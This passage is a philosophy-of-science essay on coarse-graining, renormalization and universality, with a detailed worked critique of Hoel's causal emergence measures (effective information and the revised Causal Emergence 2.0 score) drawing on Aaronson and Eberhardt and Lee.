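Chen gives an example where even the large-scale classification of a system depends on a definition. In one version of the Ising model, distant regions share information that the region between them doesn't account for, and this effect has no finite range at any temperature above zero. Yet a scheme that meets the ideal standard exactly takes the model to a state of independent coin tosses. Physicists put two states in the same phase if limited local operations can turn each into the other. The model is in the same phase as the coin tosses under a looser limit on those operations, but not under a stricter one.

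### Why blurred observations leave few parameters

Renormalization compares systems with different parameters, whereas a coarse-graining groups the states of one system. *Invariance before structure* (2026) distinguishes compression of states from compression of parameters. Universality is mostly about parameters. It implies that many differences between nickel and iron don't affect their critical exponents, but it doesn't determine which microstates of a particular iron bar to group together. Gordon and colleagues' result connects the two kinds of compression, because the magnetisation is the variable that an external magnetic field acts on.

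In *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models*, Machta, Chachra and colleagues (2013) ask why so few parameters matter at large scales. They measure a parameter's importance by its Fisher information, which is high if a small change in the parameter noticeably changes the observations.

In the first model, particles hop along a line. Seven parameters give the chances of staying put or moving up to three places in either direction. After one step, an observer who sees where the particles are can estimate all seven equally well. After many steps, the observer can easily measure whether particles are appearing or disappearing and how fast they drift. Measuring how fast they spread is harder, and measuring the remaining combinations of parameters becomes very hard.

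For example, suppose one particle has a 1/7 chance of making each of the seven moves. Another never stays put, and moves one, two or three places with probabilities of 25%, 10% and 15% in each direction. After one step their distributions are clearly different, since only the first particle can still be at its starting point. But both have an average movement of zero and a variance of four per step, so after 100 steps both have nearly the same bell-shaped distribution, with a standard deviation of 20 places. Anyone who looks only after many steps needs just the drift and the rate of spreading to make good predictions.

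The second model is a magnet of 64 by 64 spins at its critical temperature, with 13 parameters. Machta and colleagues calculated how well an observer could measure the parameters from all the spins, then from half of them, then from a quarter, and so on. Two combinations of parameters remained almost as easy to measure, while the others became harder to measure at each step. These two correspond to the distance from the critical temperature and the external field, which are the relevant parameters of renormalization.

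This explains why scientists can describe diffusion in water without knowing the shape of a water molecule. But the hierarchy depends on what the observer can see, since neither model had one when the microscopic details were visible. Someone who watches every hop has no reason to rank the drift above the chance of moving exactly two places. *Information topology identifies emergent model classes* (2014) makes the general point that a model's parameter space has no natural measure of distance until someone specifies the observations. Machta and colleagues' results for these two models cover only waiting longer and seeing fewer spins, though many other kinds of blurring might produce a similar ranking.

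### Does universality make the macroscopic level autonomous?

Philosophers have mostly discussed universality as a problem for reduction, the project of explaining higher-level theories by lower-level ones. Batterman argues that reductionists tend to answer the wrong question. A physicist could explain the rainbow in one rain shower from the sizes and shapes of its drops, and then do the same for every other shower. Together, these explanations might still not tell us why showers with different drops produce the same pattern, because for that we need to know why the differences don't matter. In *Autonomy of Theories*, Batterman (2017) raises the same question about fluid mechanics, which predicts the behaviour of fluids very well although it treats them as continuous rather than made of atoms.

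For critical phenomena, renormalization shows which variables matter. But the calculation uses a fixed point with an infinite correlation length, which no real fluid or magnet has. Batterman therefore denies that the calculation is a derivation from the bottom up.

The philosopher Jeremy Butterfield thinks emergence and reduction are compatible. *Reduction, Emergence and Renormalization* (2014) treats successful uses of renormalization as reductions in Ernest Nagel's sense, in which we deduce the higher-level theory from the lower-level one using definitions that link their terms. *Explaining universality* (2021) argues that we can explain universality without infinite systems.

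Franklin (2019), in *Universality Reduced*, thinks that earlier reductionists neglected the main assumption, that a critical system looks the same at every scale. He tries to explain this similarity across scales in fluids by how their molecules behave. At the critical point, the molecules have just enough energy to overcome the bonds that distinguish a liquid from a gas, so turning one into the other takes almost no energy. The fluid also becomes extremely easy to compress. Nothing then stops a bubble from growing, and the fluid contains bubbles of all sizes. A transparent fluid may turn milky because these bubbles scatter light. A real fluid looks the same only over a limited range of scales, and Franklin regards the infinite correlation length as an approximation that makes the mathematics manageable. He admits that his argument is heuristic, and he still thinks the higher-level explanation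 is the better one to use.

The chain of spins supports both sides to some extent. The formula tanh K′ = tanh² K follows from the microscopic probabilities without any infinite limit, as a reductionist would hope. It also shows why chains with different couplings all look like coin tosses from far enough away, which is the kind of question Batterman accuses reductionists of ignoring. But the chain has no critical point above absolute zero, so it can't settle whether the infinite limit is essential in harder cases.

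In *On the Renormalisation Group Explanation of Universality*, Franklin (2017) distinguishes two renormalization methods. One coarse-grains a lattice of spins, as in the examples above, and the other works with continuous fields. He thinks only the second adequately explains universality. If he is right, the success of that explanation gives even less support to any particular way of grouping spins.

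Morita (2026) argues in *Universality as Presupposed and Recovered Simplicity* that universality alone doesn't settle the choice between emergence and reduction. The ideal gas law is universal, since it applies to many different gases, but physicists obtain it by assuming from the start that molecules have no volume and don't attract each other. For critical phenomena, they start with varied systems and need renormalization to find out which differences they can ignore. Morita counts only the second case as emergence. McKenzie (2025) likewise writes in *Emergence* that nobody has shown that universality is necessary or sufficient for the kind of novelty he takes to define emergence.

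Batterman and Franklin agree that most microscopic details make no difference to critical exponents, but disagree about what kind of explanation this fact has. Their dispute has limited bearing on whether some variables are privileged, because even a fully autonomous theory of critical phenomena would still be about long-distance behaviour near a critical point, and someone with other questions would have no reason to use its variables.

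### Without a lattice or a critical point

Most systems that people care about aren't near a critical point, and many have no obvious equivalent of a lattice, but some of the findings still apply. Machta and colleagues report that models in systems biology also have a few combinations of parameters that matter much more than the rest, even where there is no clean separation between small and large scales. They add that this hierarchy depends on experiments that measure collective behaviour, so biologists who design experiments to measure one parameter at a time shouldn't expect to find it.

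If distance is a poor guide to which parts of a system belong together, we can try mutual information instead. *Probabilistic models, compressible interactions, and neural coding* (2021) does this for neurons. The method starts with one neuron, ranks the others by how much information they share with it, and compresses groups of 8, 16 and then 32 neurons while preserving as much of that information as possible. The larger groups need more states, whereas the spins in the chain need only one bit each however often we thin them out. The ranking also depends on which neuron we start with, a choice we didn't have to make for the chain.

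Artificial neural networks raise the same difficulty. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) propose using renormalization to find which details inside a network we can safely ignore. The scale in physics is a distance, an energy or a momentum, but in a language model it might be the length of a stretch of text or the strength of a pattern in the network's activity. Two parts of the network can also be close together by one measure and far apart by another. Greenspan and colleagues don't expect to find a single correct scheme, though they think some schemes may lead to similar descriptions. They warn that a poor choice of scale or distance could produce descriptions that nobody can interpret.

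The parts of a human body do have distances between them, but averages over long distances are a poor guide to the body's health. A clot a few millimetres wide in a heart artery can kill someone whose other tissues are all healthy.

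## Can a macroscopic description carry more causation than the microscopic one?

A doctor who explains a death by a blood clot doesn't mention the clot's molecules. But if the arrangement of the molecules is enough to stop the blood, there may be nothing left for the clot itself to cause. Philosophers call this the causal exclusion argument, and they usually take it to show that only the finest level causes anything. Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi (2013), in *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro*, agree that causation happens at only one level at a time, but deny that it has to be the finest. They propose to measure the strength of causation at every level of a system. If it peaks at a coarser level, they think that level excludes the microscopic one and "carves nature at its joints". In Quanta Magazine's *A Theory of Reality as More Than the Sum of Its Parts* (2017),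 the information theorist Simon DeDeo applies the idea to minds, saying that desires and beliefs describe real causes that a finer description would miss.

Such a measure might single out one of the eight-state chain's 878 closed partitions, which closure alone doesn't do. It would be calculated from the transition matrix, so the choice wouldn't depend on what people want to know.

### Noise and convergence

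The measure is effective information (EI), the information that the present state gives about the next one when an experimenter sets the present state at random, with every state equally likely. Noise lowers EI because the same state can then lead to several others. Convergence, where different states lead to the same one, also lowers it because one can't tell from the next state which of them the experimenter set.

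Hoel and his colleagues measure the two effects separately. For a system with n states, and with every state equally likely at the start, their definitions amount to this:

determinism = 1 − (average entropy of the next state, given the present one) / log₂ n

degeneracy = 1 − (entropy of the next state) / log₂ n

effectiveness = determinism − degeneracy

EI = log₂ n × effectiveness

The term log₂ n is the system's size in bits. If each of four states leads with certainty to a different state, effectiveness is 1 and EI is 2 bits, the maximum for four states. If every state leads to the same state, or leads to all states with equal probability, EI is zero. Merging states always reduces the size, so a coarser description can have a higher EI only if its effectiveness rises by a larger factor than its size falls.

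This is why EI rises from 0.54 bits to 1 bit when we group the eight-state chain into {1–7} and {8}. The full chain has a size of 3 bits, but its determinism is 0.18 and its degeneracy is zero, so its effectiveness is 0.18. The grouping reduces the size to 1 bit and raises the effectiveness to 1. No other partition of the chain has as high an EI.

The chain loses information through noise, but a network of six AND gates in the 2013 paper has no noise and loses information only through convergence. An AND gate is on at the next step if both its inputs are on now. The gates form three pairs in a ring, and both gates in each pair take their inputs from the two gates in the previous pair. The network has 64 microstates, so its size is 6 bits.

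Three of a pair's four possible states (both off, only the first on, only the second on) turn the next pair off. If all 64 microstates are equally likely, each pair will next be on with probability 1/4 and off with probability 3/4, so EI is 0.81 bits per pair and 2.43 bits for the network. In the macroscopic description, a pair is "on" if both its gates are on and "off" otherwise. Each pair copies the pair before it, so the eight macrostates lead to eight different macrostates, and EI is 3 bits.

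Hoel and his colleagues group time steps as well as states. One of their models has nine noisy units, loosely based on neurons, which respond to bursts of activity lasting two time steps. The model has an EI of 0.59 bits when we treat each unit and time step separately, and 3.51 bits when we group the units in threes and the steps in twos.

A coarser description can't be more effective than the microscopic one if the microscopic one already has an effectiveness of 1, which is the case whenever each state leads with certainty to a state that no other state leads to. The reversible laws of classical mechanics meet this condition. Walker (2016), in *Perspective on Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro*, asks whether causal emergence can still occur if we start from the deepest level of physics rather than from gates or neurons, which are already macroscopic. Hoel regards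 this as an open question but points out that any system that isn't completely isolated receives noise from outside. However, what counts as outside noise depends on where we draw the system's boundary. If we include more of the surroundings, the noise becomes part of the dynamics.

### Codes and channels

The 2013 paper left it unclear why discarding detail should increase information. In the paper on maps and territories, which appeared in a journal in 2017, Hoel answers with an analogy from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. A channel, such as a noisy telephone line, turns inputs into outputs with fixed probabilities. How much information gets through also depends on how often the sender uses each input. The capacity of a channel is the most that can get through for any choice of input probabilities:

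C = max I(X; Y), where the maximum is over all distributions of the input X.

Suppose someone sends messages through the eight-state chain by setting its state for another person to read one step later. A sender who treats the eight states as eight symbols tries to send 3 bits at a time, but only 0.54 bits get through. A sender who treats states 1 to 7 as one symbol and state 8 as another, and uses the two symbols equally often, sends 1 bit at a time without errors, which is the channel's capacity. Hoel compares a macroscopic description to an error-correcting code and defines a system's causal capacity as the highest EI that any permitted description of it achieves.

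The causal capacity can be lower than the channel capacity, because a grouping allows only certain input probabilities. Hoel also permits descriptions that leave some states out, or that hold part of the system at a fixed value. In one of his examples, six of a chain's eight states lead anywhere at random, and leaving those six out raises the chain's EI from 0.63 bits to 1 bit. In a larger example, the causal capacity moves closer to the channel capacity as he allows more kinds of description, so the description with the highest EI depends on which kinds are allowed.

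Another weakness of the analogy is that a sender can reach the capacity of the eight-state chain without macrostates. Setting state 1 half the time and state 8 the other half also gets 1 bit through. The capacity is a property of the microscopic transition matrix, and the sender reaches it by choosing the right inputs.

### Where the extra bits come from

We can check how much of the gain comes from the grouping itself. Let p be the probability that the experimenter puts the system in state 8, with the remaining probability divided among states 1 to 7 in any way.

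1. The next state is 8 with probability p, and otherwise it is equally likely to be any of states 1 to 7. Its entropy is H(p) + (1 − p) log₂ 7, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p.
2. Someone who knows that the present state is 8 has no uncertainty about the next one. Someone who knows that it is one of the other seven has log₂ 7 bits. On average, that leaves (1 − p) log₂ 7 bits.
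3. The microscopic information is the difference between the two, which is H(p).
4. The present macrostate is also like a coin with bias p, and it determines the next macrostate. So the macroscopic information is H(p) too.

The two descriptions carry the same information for every value of p. If we give the eight microstates equal probabilities, p is 1/8 and H(p) is 0.54 bits. If we give the two macrostates equal probabilities, p is 1/2 and H(p) is 1 bit. The gain therefore comes entirely from moving p from 1/8 to 1/2. The ring of AND gates works the same way. If we set each pair independently and turn both its gates on with probability q, both descriptions carry 3H(q) bits. Giving the macrostates equal probabilities, instead of the microstates, moves q from 1/4 to 1/2.

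The chain's dynamics don't determine which value of p to use. If the chain starts in state 8 with probability p, and is otherwise equally likely to start in any of the other seven states, these probabilities stay the same at every later step. Every value of p, whether 1/2, 1/8 or 0.9, therefore gives a stationary distribution.

The computer scientist Aaronson, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, raised this objection in 2017. In his version of the chain, states 1 to 7 all lead to state 1, so the information is lost through convergence and not through noise, but the scores are again 0.54 bits and 1 bit. He calls the gain a "normalization issue". For a fair comparison, he thinks, the probabilities of the macrostates should be the sums of the probabilities of their microstates. A standard theorem, the data-processing inequality, then rules out any gain. For any grouping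 f,

I(f(X); f(Y)) ≤ I(X; Y),

because someone who knows the microstate can work out the macrostate, but not the other way round.

Hoel answered in the comments under Aaronson's post that there is no conflict with the theorem. The theorem applies to a fixed distribution of inputs, whereas causal emergence involves changing the inputs, as a code does. He is right, but he thereby concedes the mathematical part of the objection. We can always divide the move to a coarser description into two steps, first changing the interventions and then merging the states. By the theorem, merging never adds information, so in any system a gain must come from the change of interventions. The physicist Jacques Distler made a similar point in the same discussion, that choosing one distribution from all the possible ones adds information that the microphysics doesn't determine.

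### A separate trial for each level

Hoel's main reply is that each level needs its own randomized trial. An experimenter who tests a light switch puts it up half the time and down half the time. If Aaronson's rule were correct, Hoel argues, the experimenter would first have to count the microscopic arrangements that correspond to "up" and to "down", and weight the two positions accordingly. The strength of the connection between switch and bulb would then depend on irrelevant facts about atoms. Weighting the positions by how often people use them would be no better, since a switch that people rarely touch can still work perfectly.

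These are good reasons not to weight the positions of a switch by counting microstates. But the microscopic EI of the eight-state chain depends on the same kind of weighting, since {1–7} gets seven times the weight of {8} because it contains seven times as many microstates. If such weights are meaningless for the switch, it isn't clear why 0.54 bits should be the right figure for causation at the microscopic level. The claim that the macroscopic level carries more causation depends on a comparison with that figure.

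The comparison with randomized trials doesn't support equal weights either. Researchers randomize so that the treatment is independent of everything else that might affect the outcome. A trial that gives a drug to a third of its patients, chosen at random, estimates the same recovery rates as one that gives it to half. Likewise, an experimenter can learn the whole transition matrix from any distribution of interventions that tries every state often enough, even though EI depends on which distribution is used.

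Hoel also replies that a system's surroundings may supply the inputs, for instance by pushing the chain into state 8 about half the time. Aaronson answers that nature could just as well produce many other distributions. Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, add that a sender ought to aim for a channel's capacity, but an inexperienced one may fall short of it. Similarly, a system with high causal capacity could exhibit causal emergence, but only observation can show whether anything drives it with the right inputs.

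A referee of Eberhardt and Lee's paper agreed that the gain depends on using incompatible interventions at the two levels, but saw nothing wrong with this if we want to know about a mechanism in itself rather than what it usually does. This seems reasonable for comparing two switches, but it is less convincing for comparing two descriptions of one switch, because then the mechanism is the same and only the interventions differ.

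Other measures of causation share this difficulty. *Consilience in Causation* reports causal emergence in more than a dozen measures from different fields, and finds EI the most conservative of them, but someone still has to specify the interventions to apply these measures. In *A primer on causal emergence*, Hoel (2021) accepts that nobody has proved that EI is the uniquely correct measure, and considers this a more serious worry than Aaronson's.

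### Merging states that behave differently

In the eight-state chain, the winning grouping at least merges states that behave identically. Eberhardt and Lee looked for cases where maximising EI merges states that don't. They searched three-state systems whose probabilities are multiples of 0.1 and found this one:

| State now | Probability of state 1 next | Probability of state 2 next | Probability of state 3 next |
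|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

State 1 is twice as likely as state 2 to lead to state 3, from which the system never returns. States 1 and 2 also differ in how they lead to each other. Yet merging states 1 and 2 raises EI from 0.6787 to 0.6788 bits, so by Hoel's definition a macroscopic cause has emerged.

To see what happened, we can calculate the information at both levels for both sets of interventions.

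| Probabilities of setting states 1, 2 and 3 | Information with three states (bits) | Information with states 1 and 2 merged (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.679 | 0.581 |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 0.752 | 0.679 |

In each row, the microscopic description carries more information. The theory compares the top left figure with the bottom right one. Changing the interventions adds 0.0737 bits, and merging the states then removes 0.0736.

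Eberhardt and Lee then change the first row of the transition matrix to 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. States 1 and 2 still resemble each other more than either resembles state 3, but maximising EI now keeps them apart, because EI is 0.761 bits when they are separate and 0.758 when they are grouped. The change also gives the two states the same probability of moving to state 3, so the grouping {1, 2}, {3} is now exactly closed. In these two examples, therefore, maximising EI selects the grouping only when it has no exact law of its own.

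It can even separate states with identical rows. In another of Eberhardt and Lee's examples, states 2 and 3 both lead to state 3 with certainty, while state 1 leads to state 2 with probability 0.2 and to state 3 with probability 0.8. States 2 and 3 have the same effects, but merging them would hide the only difference between state 1 and the other two, which is that state 1 sometimes leads to state 2. This happens because the theory requires causes and effects to be grouped in the same way. Eberhardt and Lee point out that we could easily drop this requirement.

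### What it means to change total cholesterol

Merging unlike states makes it unclear what an intervention on the macrostate is. Eberhardt and Lee illustrate this with total cholesterol, an example they take from the philosophers Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines. Suppose that total cholesterol consists of high-density (HDL) and low-density (LDL) cholesterol, which have opposite effects on heart disease. Then the effect of raising total cholesterol by a given amount depends on which kind increases, so Eberhardt and Lee call the intervention ambiguous. They think such ambiguity probably led scientists to replace total cholesterol with HDL and LDL in accounts of what causes heart disease.

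Hoel's theory always gives a definite answer because it defines setting a macrostate as setting each of its microstates with equal probability. For cholesterol, this would be like assuming that every change is half HDL and half LDL. But each drug or diet changes the two in its own proportions, so the average may not describe the effect of any real treatment.

The same rule has odd results for a thermostat. Setting it to 80°F would mean averaging over every arrangement of the air's molecules with the right mean energy, including extremely uneven ones. Eberhardt and Lee find it more realistic to suppose that the intervention produces one particular microstate, perhaps the one at 80°F closest to the air's previous state.

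They also claim that if one microstate kills an animal and another in the same macrostate leaves it alive, the theory implies that the animal is half-dead. The theory actually averages probabilities, so it implies a 50% chance that the animal is dead. That is correct if the two microstates are equally likely, but nothing about the macrostate makes them equally likely.

One referee of Eberhardt and Lee's paper doubted that cholesterol is a good counterexample. If HDL and LDL counteract each other, merging them should weaken the causal connection, so maximising EI would tend to keep them separate. The three-state system shows that we can't rely on this, although the gain in EI there is tiny. Another referee explained why averaging over versions of a cause is worse than averaging over patients. Patients can respond differently to the same drug, and the average response is still useful. But causal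 models assume that a variable's effect doesn't depend on how we set it, and the effect of total cholesterol does.

Requiring every intervention to be perfectly unambiguous would rule out nearly all coarse-graining. Eberhardt and Lee would allow merging microstates that have very similar effects, and they suggest choosing the effect first. Predicting exactly where a penalty kick will cross the goal line requires a very precise description of the kick, but a goalkeeper who only has to decide whether to dive left or right can use a very coarse one. This approach uses the probability of each effect given each intervention, and doesn't need the probabilities of the interventions themselves. It makes the grouping observer-relative, since the grouping depends on which effect someone wants to predict and how finely. The approach also explains why economists, biologists and chemists can all find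 real causes at different levels.

### Time steps and ties

A good grouping shouldn't depend on how often someone takes measurements. We could find the best grouping for one time step and then work out how the macrostates behave over two steps, or we could work out how the microstates behave over two steps and then find the best grouping. Eberhardt and Lee argue that both orders should give the same description, and show that they usually don't when the grouping is chosen to maximize effective information (EI).

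In their example, state 1 leads to states 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. State 2 leads to them with probabilities 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, and state 3 leads to states 1 and 2 with probability 0.5 each. Merging states 1 and 2 raises EI from 0.283 to 0.311 bits over one step, but lowers it from 0.0524 to 0.0488 bits over two steps. An observer would therefore report causal emergence when measuring the system at every step, but not when measuring it at every other step.

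The grouping {1, 2}, {3} is exactly closed, so its law for one step also gives correct predictions for two. Only its EI relative to that of the microscopic description has changed. A defender of the theory could answer that we should also search over time intervals, as Hoel and his colleagues did in their model of bursts, and choose the interval with the highest EI. Here that would select one step. But the length of a model's shortest step usually reflects how often someone collected data.

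Maximising EI may also fail to pick out a single grouping. Eberhardt and Lee suspect that some system of five states has two best groupings, {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5} and {1, 3}, {2, 4, 5}, neither of which refines the other, but they haven't found such a system. Ties between groupings of the same size are easier to construct, because symmetry can guarantee them. One example is a system in which state 4 always returns to itself, while each of states 1, 2 and 3 returns to itself with probability 0.62 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.19.

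| Grouping | EI (bits) |
|---|---|
| All four states separate | 0.996 |
| States 1, 2 and 3 merged | 1.000 |
| Any two of states 1, 2 and 3 merged | 1.014 |

Three partitions tie for first place, one merging states 1 and 2, one merging 1 and 3, and one merging 2 and 3. They score highest because merging two states raises the probability of setting state 4 from 1/4 to 1/3, closer to 1/2, while keeping some of the distinctions among the other states. But the three states play exactly the same part in the dynamics, so nothing about the system favors merging one pair over another. Most systems aren't symmetrical, and exact ties may be rare. Near-ties would be almost as bad in practice, since a small error in measuring the probabilities could put a quite different partition first.

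### New powers or better explanations

A higher EI for one description shows that causation really happens at that level only if we assume that causation happens at a single level. Aaronson rejects this assumption. If he drops a rock, it falls because he let go, because it is heavier than air, because the Earth is nearby and because spacetime is curved. All of these answers are correct, and the best one depends on what the questioner cares about, so his four-year-old daughter and Einstein would need different answers. Without the assumption, the other descriptions can still be true even if one has a higher EI. Hoel has since revised the theory so that several levels can contribute at once.

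Even if one description clearly comes out ahead, what it describes needn't have any causal powers of its own. Dewhurst points out that Hoel relies on an interventionist account of causation, which philosophers designed to clarify how scientists form and test explanations. That account can show that one causal explanation is more reliable than another, but it isn't well suited to showing that something has a power its parts lack.

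Intervening on a macrostate also poses a difficulty, because putting the eight-state chain into the macrostate {1–7} means putting it into one of seven microstates. Philosophers call an intervention fat-handed if it changes more than its target, and every intervention on a macrostate seems to be fat-handed. Dewhurst argues that if such an intervention produced extra causal power at the higher level, there would have to be a matching change at the lower level. Since only the description has changed, he concludes that the emergence is only epistemic. He allows, however, that if causation consists only of patterns of information, this weak kind of emergence may be all anyone could want from higher-level causation.

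Dewhurst still considers EI a useful guide to when a coarse description will serve us better than a fine one, though the answer depends on what we can set and read. Someone whose equipment can only set and read the macrostates of the eight-state chain will learn a full bit from each trial by setting each macrostate half the time, but someone who can control the microstates can learn the same bit by using only states 1 and 8.

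## Does the revised theory of causal emergence remove the dependence on chosen interventions?

The original theory of causal emergence found a gain in the eight-state chain only because it changed how often the experimenter sets state 8. Hoel has since revised the theory, and Jansma and Hoel write that the earlier mathematical criticisms no longer apply. In the revised version, a coarse description can score higher than a fine one even when both use matching interventions. If that higher score depended only on the system, we would have a good argument that some groupings are privileged.

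### A score for every level

Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, replaces effective information (EI) with a score that he calculates separately for each level of description:

score = determinism + specificity − 1

Specificity is 1 minus degeneracy, so the score equals the effectiveness of the original theory. Hoel used to multiply effectiveness by the size of the system, log₂ n, to get EI. Hoel (2026) explains in *Quantifying emergent complexity* that the size term differs from level to level, which makes changes in the strength of causation hard to follow.

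The theory then divides the credit among levels. Hoel starts with the full list of microstates, merges states step by step, and credits each description with any increase in the score over the previous one. In one example, four of a system's eight states have identical rows in the transition matrix. The score rises from 0.66 for the eight separate states to 1 when those four merge, so the system has 0.33 of causal emergence (figures rounded). Further merging doesn't raise the score. The microscopic description keeps its credit of 0.66, so a coarser level no longer excludes it.

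A single path from fine to coarse misses most partitions, so Jansma and Hoel search all of them. A partition gets credit only if it scores higher than every finer partition that can be merged to form it. Their five-state system has one source state, two states that form a cycle and two sinks. Five of its 52 partitions get credit, and the partition into source, cycle and sinks gets the most. Another system has six states and a microscopic score of 0.63. Grouping the states into suitable pairs raises the score to 0.84, while a poor grouping of the same size lowers it to 0.13.

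The new score avoids some of EI's odd results. In the symmetrical four-state system where three partitions tied for the highest EI, merging any two of the three interchangeable states gives a score of 0.64, but merging all three gives 1. The natural grouping now has the highest score, and the three tied partitions can share the smaller credit. In the system where merging two states raised EI over one time step but lowered it over two, the merge raises the new score from 0.18 to 0.31 over one step and from 0.033 to 0.049 over two.

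### A dozen measures and three kinds of intervention

Hoel argues that the revised theory rests on something more general than one measure. *Consilience in Causation*, which he wrote with Renzo Comolatti, compares more than a dozen measures of causal strength from philosophy, psychology, statistics and other fields. Almost all of them combine sufficiency and necessity. The sufficiency of a cause c for an effect e is the probability of e given c. Its necessity is 1 minus the probability that e would happen if some other cause had occurred instead of c. Determinism and specificity are entropy-based versions of these two quantities.

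To calculate necessity, someone has to say how likely each of the other causes is. Comolatti and Hoel try three options:

- The observed distribution uses the system's own long-run frequencies. A system that has settled permanently into one state then shows no causation at all, because nothing else ever happens.
- The uniform distribution gives every state the same probability. Comolatti and Hoel admit that it can lead to absurd results. If your friend forgets to water your plant and it dies, the Queen of England's failure to water it counts as a cause just as much as your friend's.
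- A local distribution considers only states close to the actual one, for instance those that differ from it in a single binary digit. Comolatti and Hoel prefer this option, though they grant that it leaves open how close is close enough.

The main test system has 16 microstates in two groups of eight. At every step it jumps from one group to the other, and an adjustable amount of noise affects where in the new group it lands. At the group level, the system therefore always alternates between on and off, however noisy the microstates are. Every measure shows causal emergence for at least some transitions and settings, and the effect is largest when the microscopic level is noisiest. Networks of noisy logic gates give similar results for most of the measures.

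The one exception is EI with the observed distribution, which shows no average gain, although some individual transitions still show one. An earlier version, *Causal Emergence Is Widespread Across Measures of Causation* (Comolatti and Hoel, 2022), points out that EI with observed frequencies is just mutual information, which researchers don't traditionally count as a measure of causation.

Aaronson would also expect the exception, since merging states can never add bits if the macrostates inherit their probabilities from the microstates. Most of the other measures depend on the probabilities of particular effects instead of counting bits, and a broader effect is more probable than a narrower one. A die is more likely to land on an even number than on a four, but that doesn't mean even numbers have stronger causes. So the measures could agree because the effects are broader, and therefore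 more probable, at the coarser level.

### Dividing by a smaller number

We can check whether this happens in Hoel's new score by writing out its two terms for any intervention distribution:

determinism = 1 − H(next | now) / log₂ n

specificity = H(next) / log₂ n

Adding them and subtracting 1 gives

score = I(now; next) / log₂ n.

The score is therefore the mutual information between the present and next states, divided by the size of the description. Merging states reduces the divisor regardless of the dynamics.

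Hoel demonstrates the revised theory on a chain with two closed blocks of four states each. From any state, the chain moves to one of the four states in the same block, each with probability 1/4. If all eight states are equally likely at the start, they stay equally likely, and each block has a probability of 1/2. The interventions at the two levels then match, as Aaronson requires. The table compares this chain with the eight-state chain from earlier sections, grouped into {1–7} and {8}.

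| Chain and interventions | Information, eight states (bits) | Information, two groups (bits) | Score, eight states | Score, two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two blocks of four, matched | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 1 |
| {1–7} and {8}, matched | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| {1–7} and {8}, uniform at each level | 0.54 | 1 | 0.18 | 1 |

In the first two rows, both levels carry the same information. The score triples because we divide by log₂ 8 = 3 at the finer level and by log₂ 2 = 1 at the coarser one. In the third row, which follows Hoel's recommendation to use uniform interventions at every level, the score rises by 0.82. The smaller divisor accounts for 0.36 of this, and the change of interventions for the other 0.46.

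Hoel is therefore right that the revised theory can find emergence without a uniform distribution. But its gain under matched interventions depends entirely on the decision to divide by log₂ n. The amount of emergence also still varies with the interventions. Under matched interventions, the eight-state chain has a gain of ⅔H(p), where p is the probability of state 8 and H(p) is the entropy of a coin with bias p. That gain can be anything from almost zero to two-thirds, and the chain doesn't determine which value of p to use.

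The chain with two blocks is equivalent to a switch that never moves and two coins tossed at every step. Three binary digits describe the state, but only the switch affects what happens next. The score is 1 if we leave out the coins and 1/(1 + k) if we include k of them. With ten coins, the microscopic score is 1/11, so ignoring them produces a gain of 10/11. Adding coins increases the irrelevant detail in the microscopic description without changing how the switch works. Comolatti and Hoel say that an investigator may start from whatever microscopic level suits the field, such as synapses in neuroscience, so the amount of emergence depends partly on where the investigator starts.

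Hoel has a reasonable case for measuring strength separately at each level. We would not explain a thermostat's reading of 20°C by listing the position of every particle in the room, because many other arrangements would have produced the same reading. The temperature was necessary for the reading, but the exact arrangement wasn't. Hoel makes the same point with a light switch, whose atoms we don't count. On this view, a level's score measures how reliably its own states produce their effects, and it makes sense to compare that with the best possible score for a description of that size.

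This makes the score a measure of efficiency. With uniform interventions, it is the same quantity as Shalizi and Moore's predictive efficiency, and it also gives a perfect score to useless variables, such as whether the number of molecules in a sealed box is odd or even. Efficiencies are awkward to add up as shares of a system's causation, because each has a different denominator. For example, a shop that sells all ten of its loaves is more efficient than one that sells ten out of thirty, but both sell the same number of loaves.

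Hoel also calculates a version of the score without logarithms, sufficiency + necessity − 1. In the chain with two blocks, any one state has a sufficiency of 1/4 for a particular next state in its block. Its necessity is 25/28, because a randomly chosen one of the other seven states would produce that next state with probability 3/28. The score is 1/7 for single states and 1 for blocks, but moving from states to blocks changes both the cause and the effect. If the cause remains a single state and only the effect becomes a block, the sufficiency rises to 1 and the necessity falls to 4/7, since three of the other seven states would also have led to that block. The score is then 4/7, so half of the gain can be obtained just by predicting the next block, which is easier than predicting the next state.

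The rise from 4/7 to 1 more plausibly reflects the chain itself. All four states in a block have the same effects, so no single state is necessary for the next block, but the block as a whole is. This comparison doesn't use a logarithm, but we had to choose an effect before making it.

### Credit for groupings without laws

In his 2025 paper, Hoel rules out bad groupings by checking each one for consistency. He places a walker on every microstate in turn and compares what the micro and macro levels predict for its next five moves. He discards the grouping if the predictions differ at all, which leaves only closed partitions. Jansma and Hoel drop this requirement. They say that checking consistency didn't significantly change their results, but they don't show the data.

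It can matter a great deal in other systems. In the last section's three-state system, maximising EI merged two states that behaved quite differently, for a gain of only 0.0001 bits. In the revised theory, the same merger raises the score from 0.43 to 0.68. The consistency check would rule out this merger, but without the check it counts as strong emergence. The result doesn't depend on uniform interventions. With matched ones, the merger reduces the information from 0.679 to 0.581 bits, but the score still rises to 0.58. When we merge eight states into two, the score can rise even if we lose almost two-thirds of the information, because the divisor is smaller.

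Liu and Zhang set a stricter standard for a usable coarse-graining. A macroscopic law must closely reproduce the grouped dynamics, and a macrostate must be able to stand in for the microstates it summarises. The three-state merger fails the first condition unless we accept a large tolerance.

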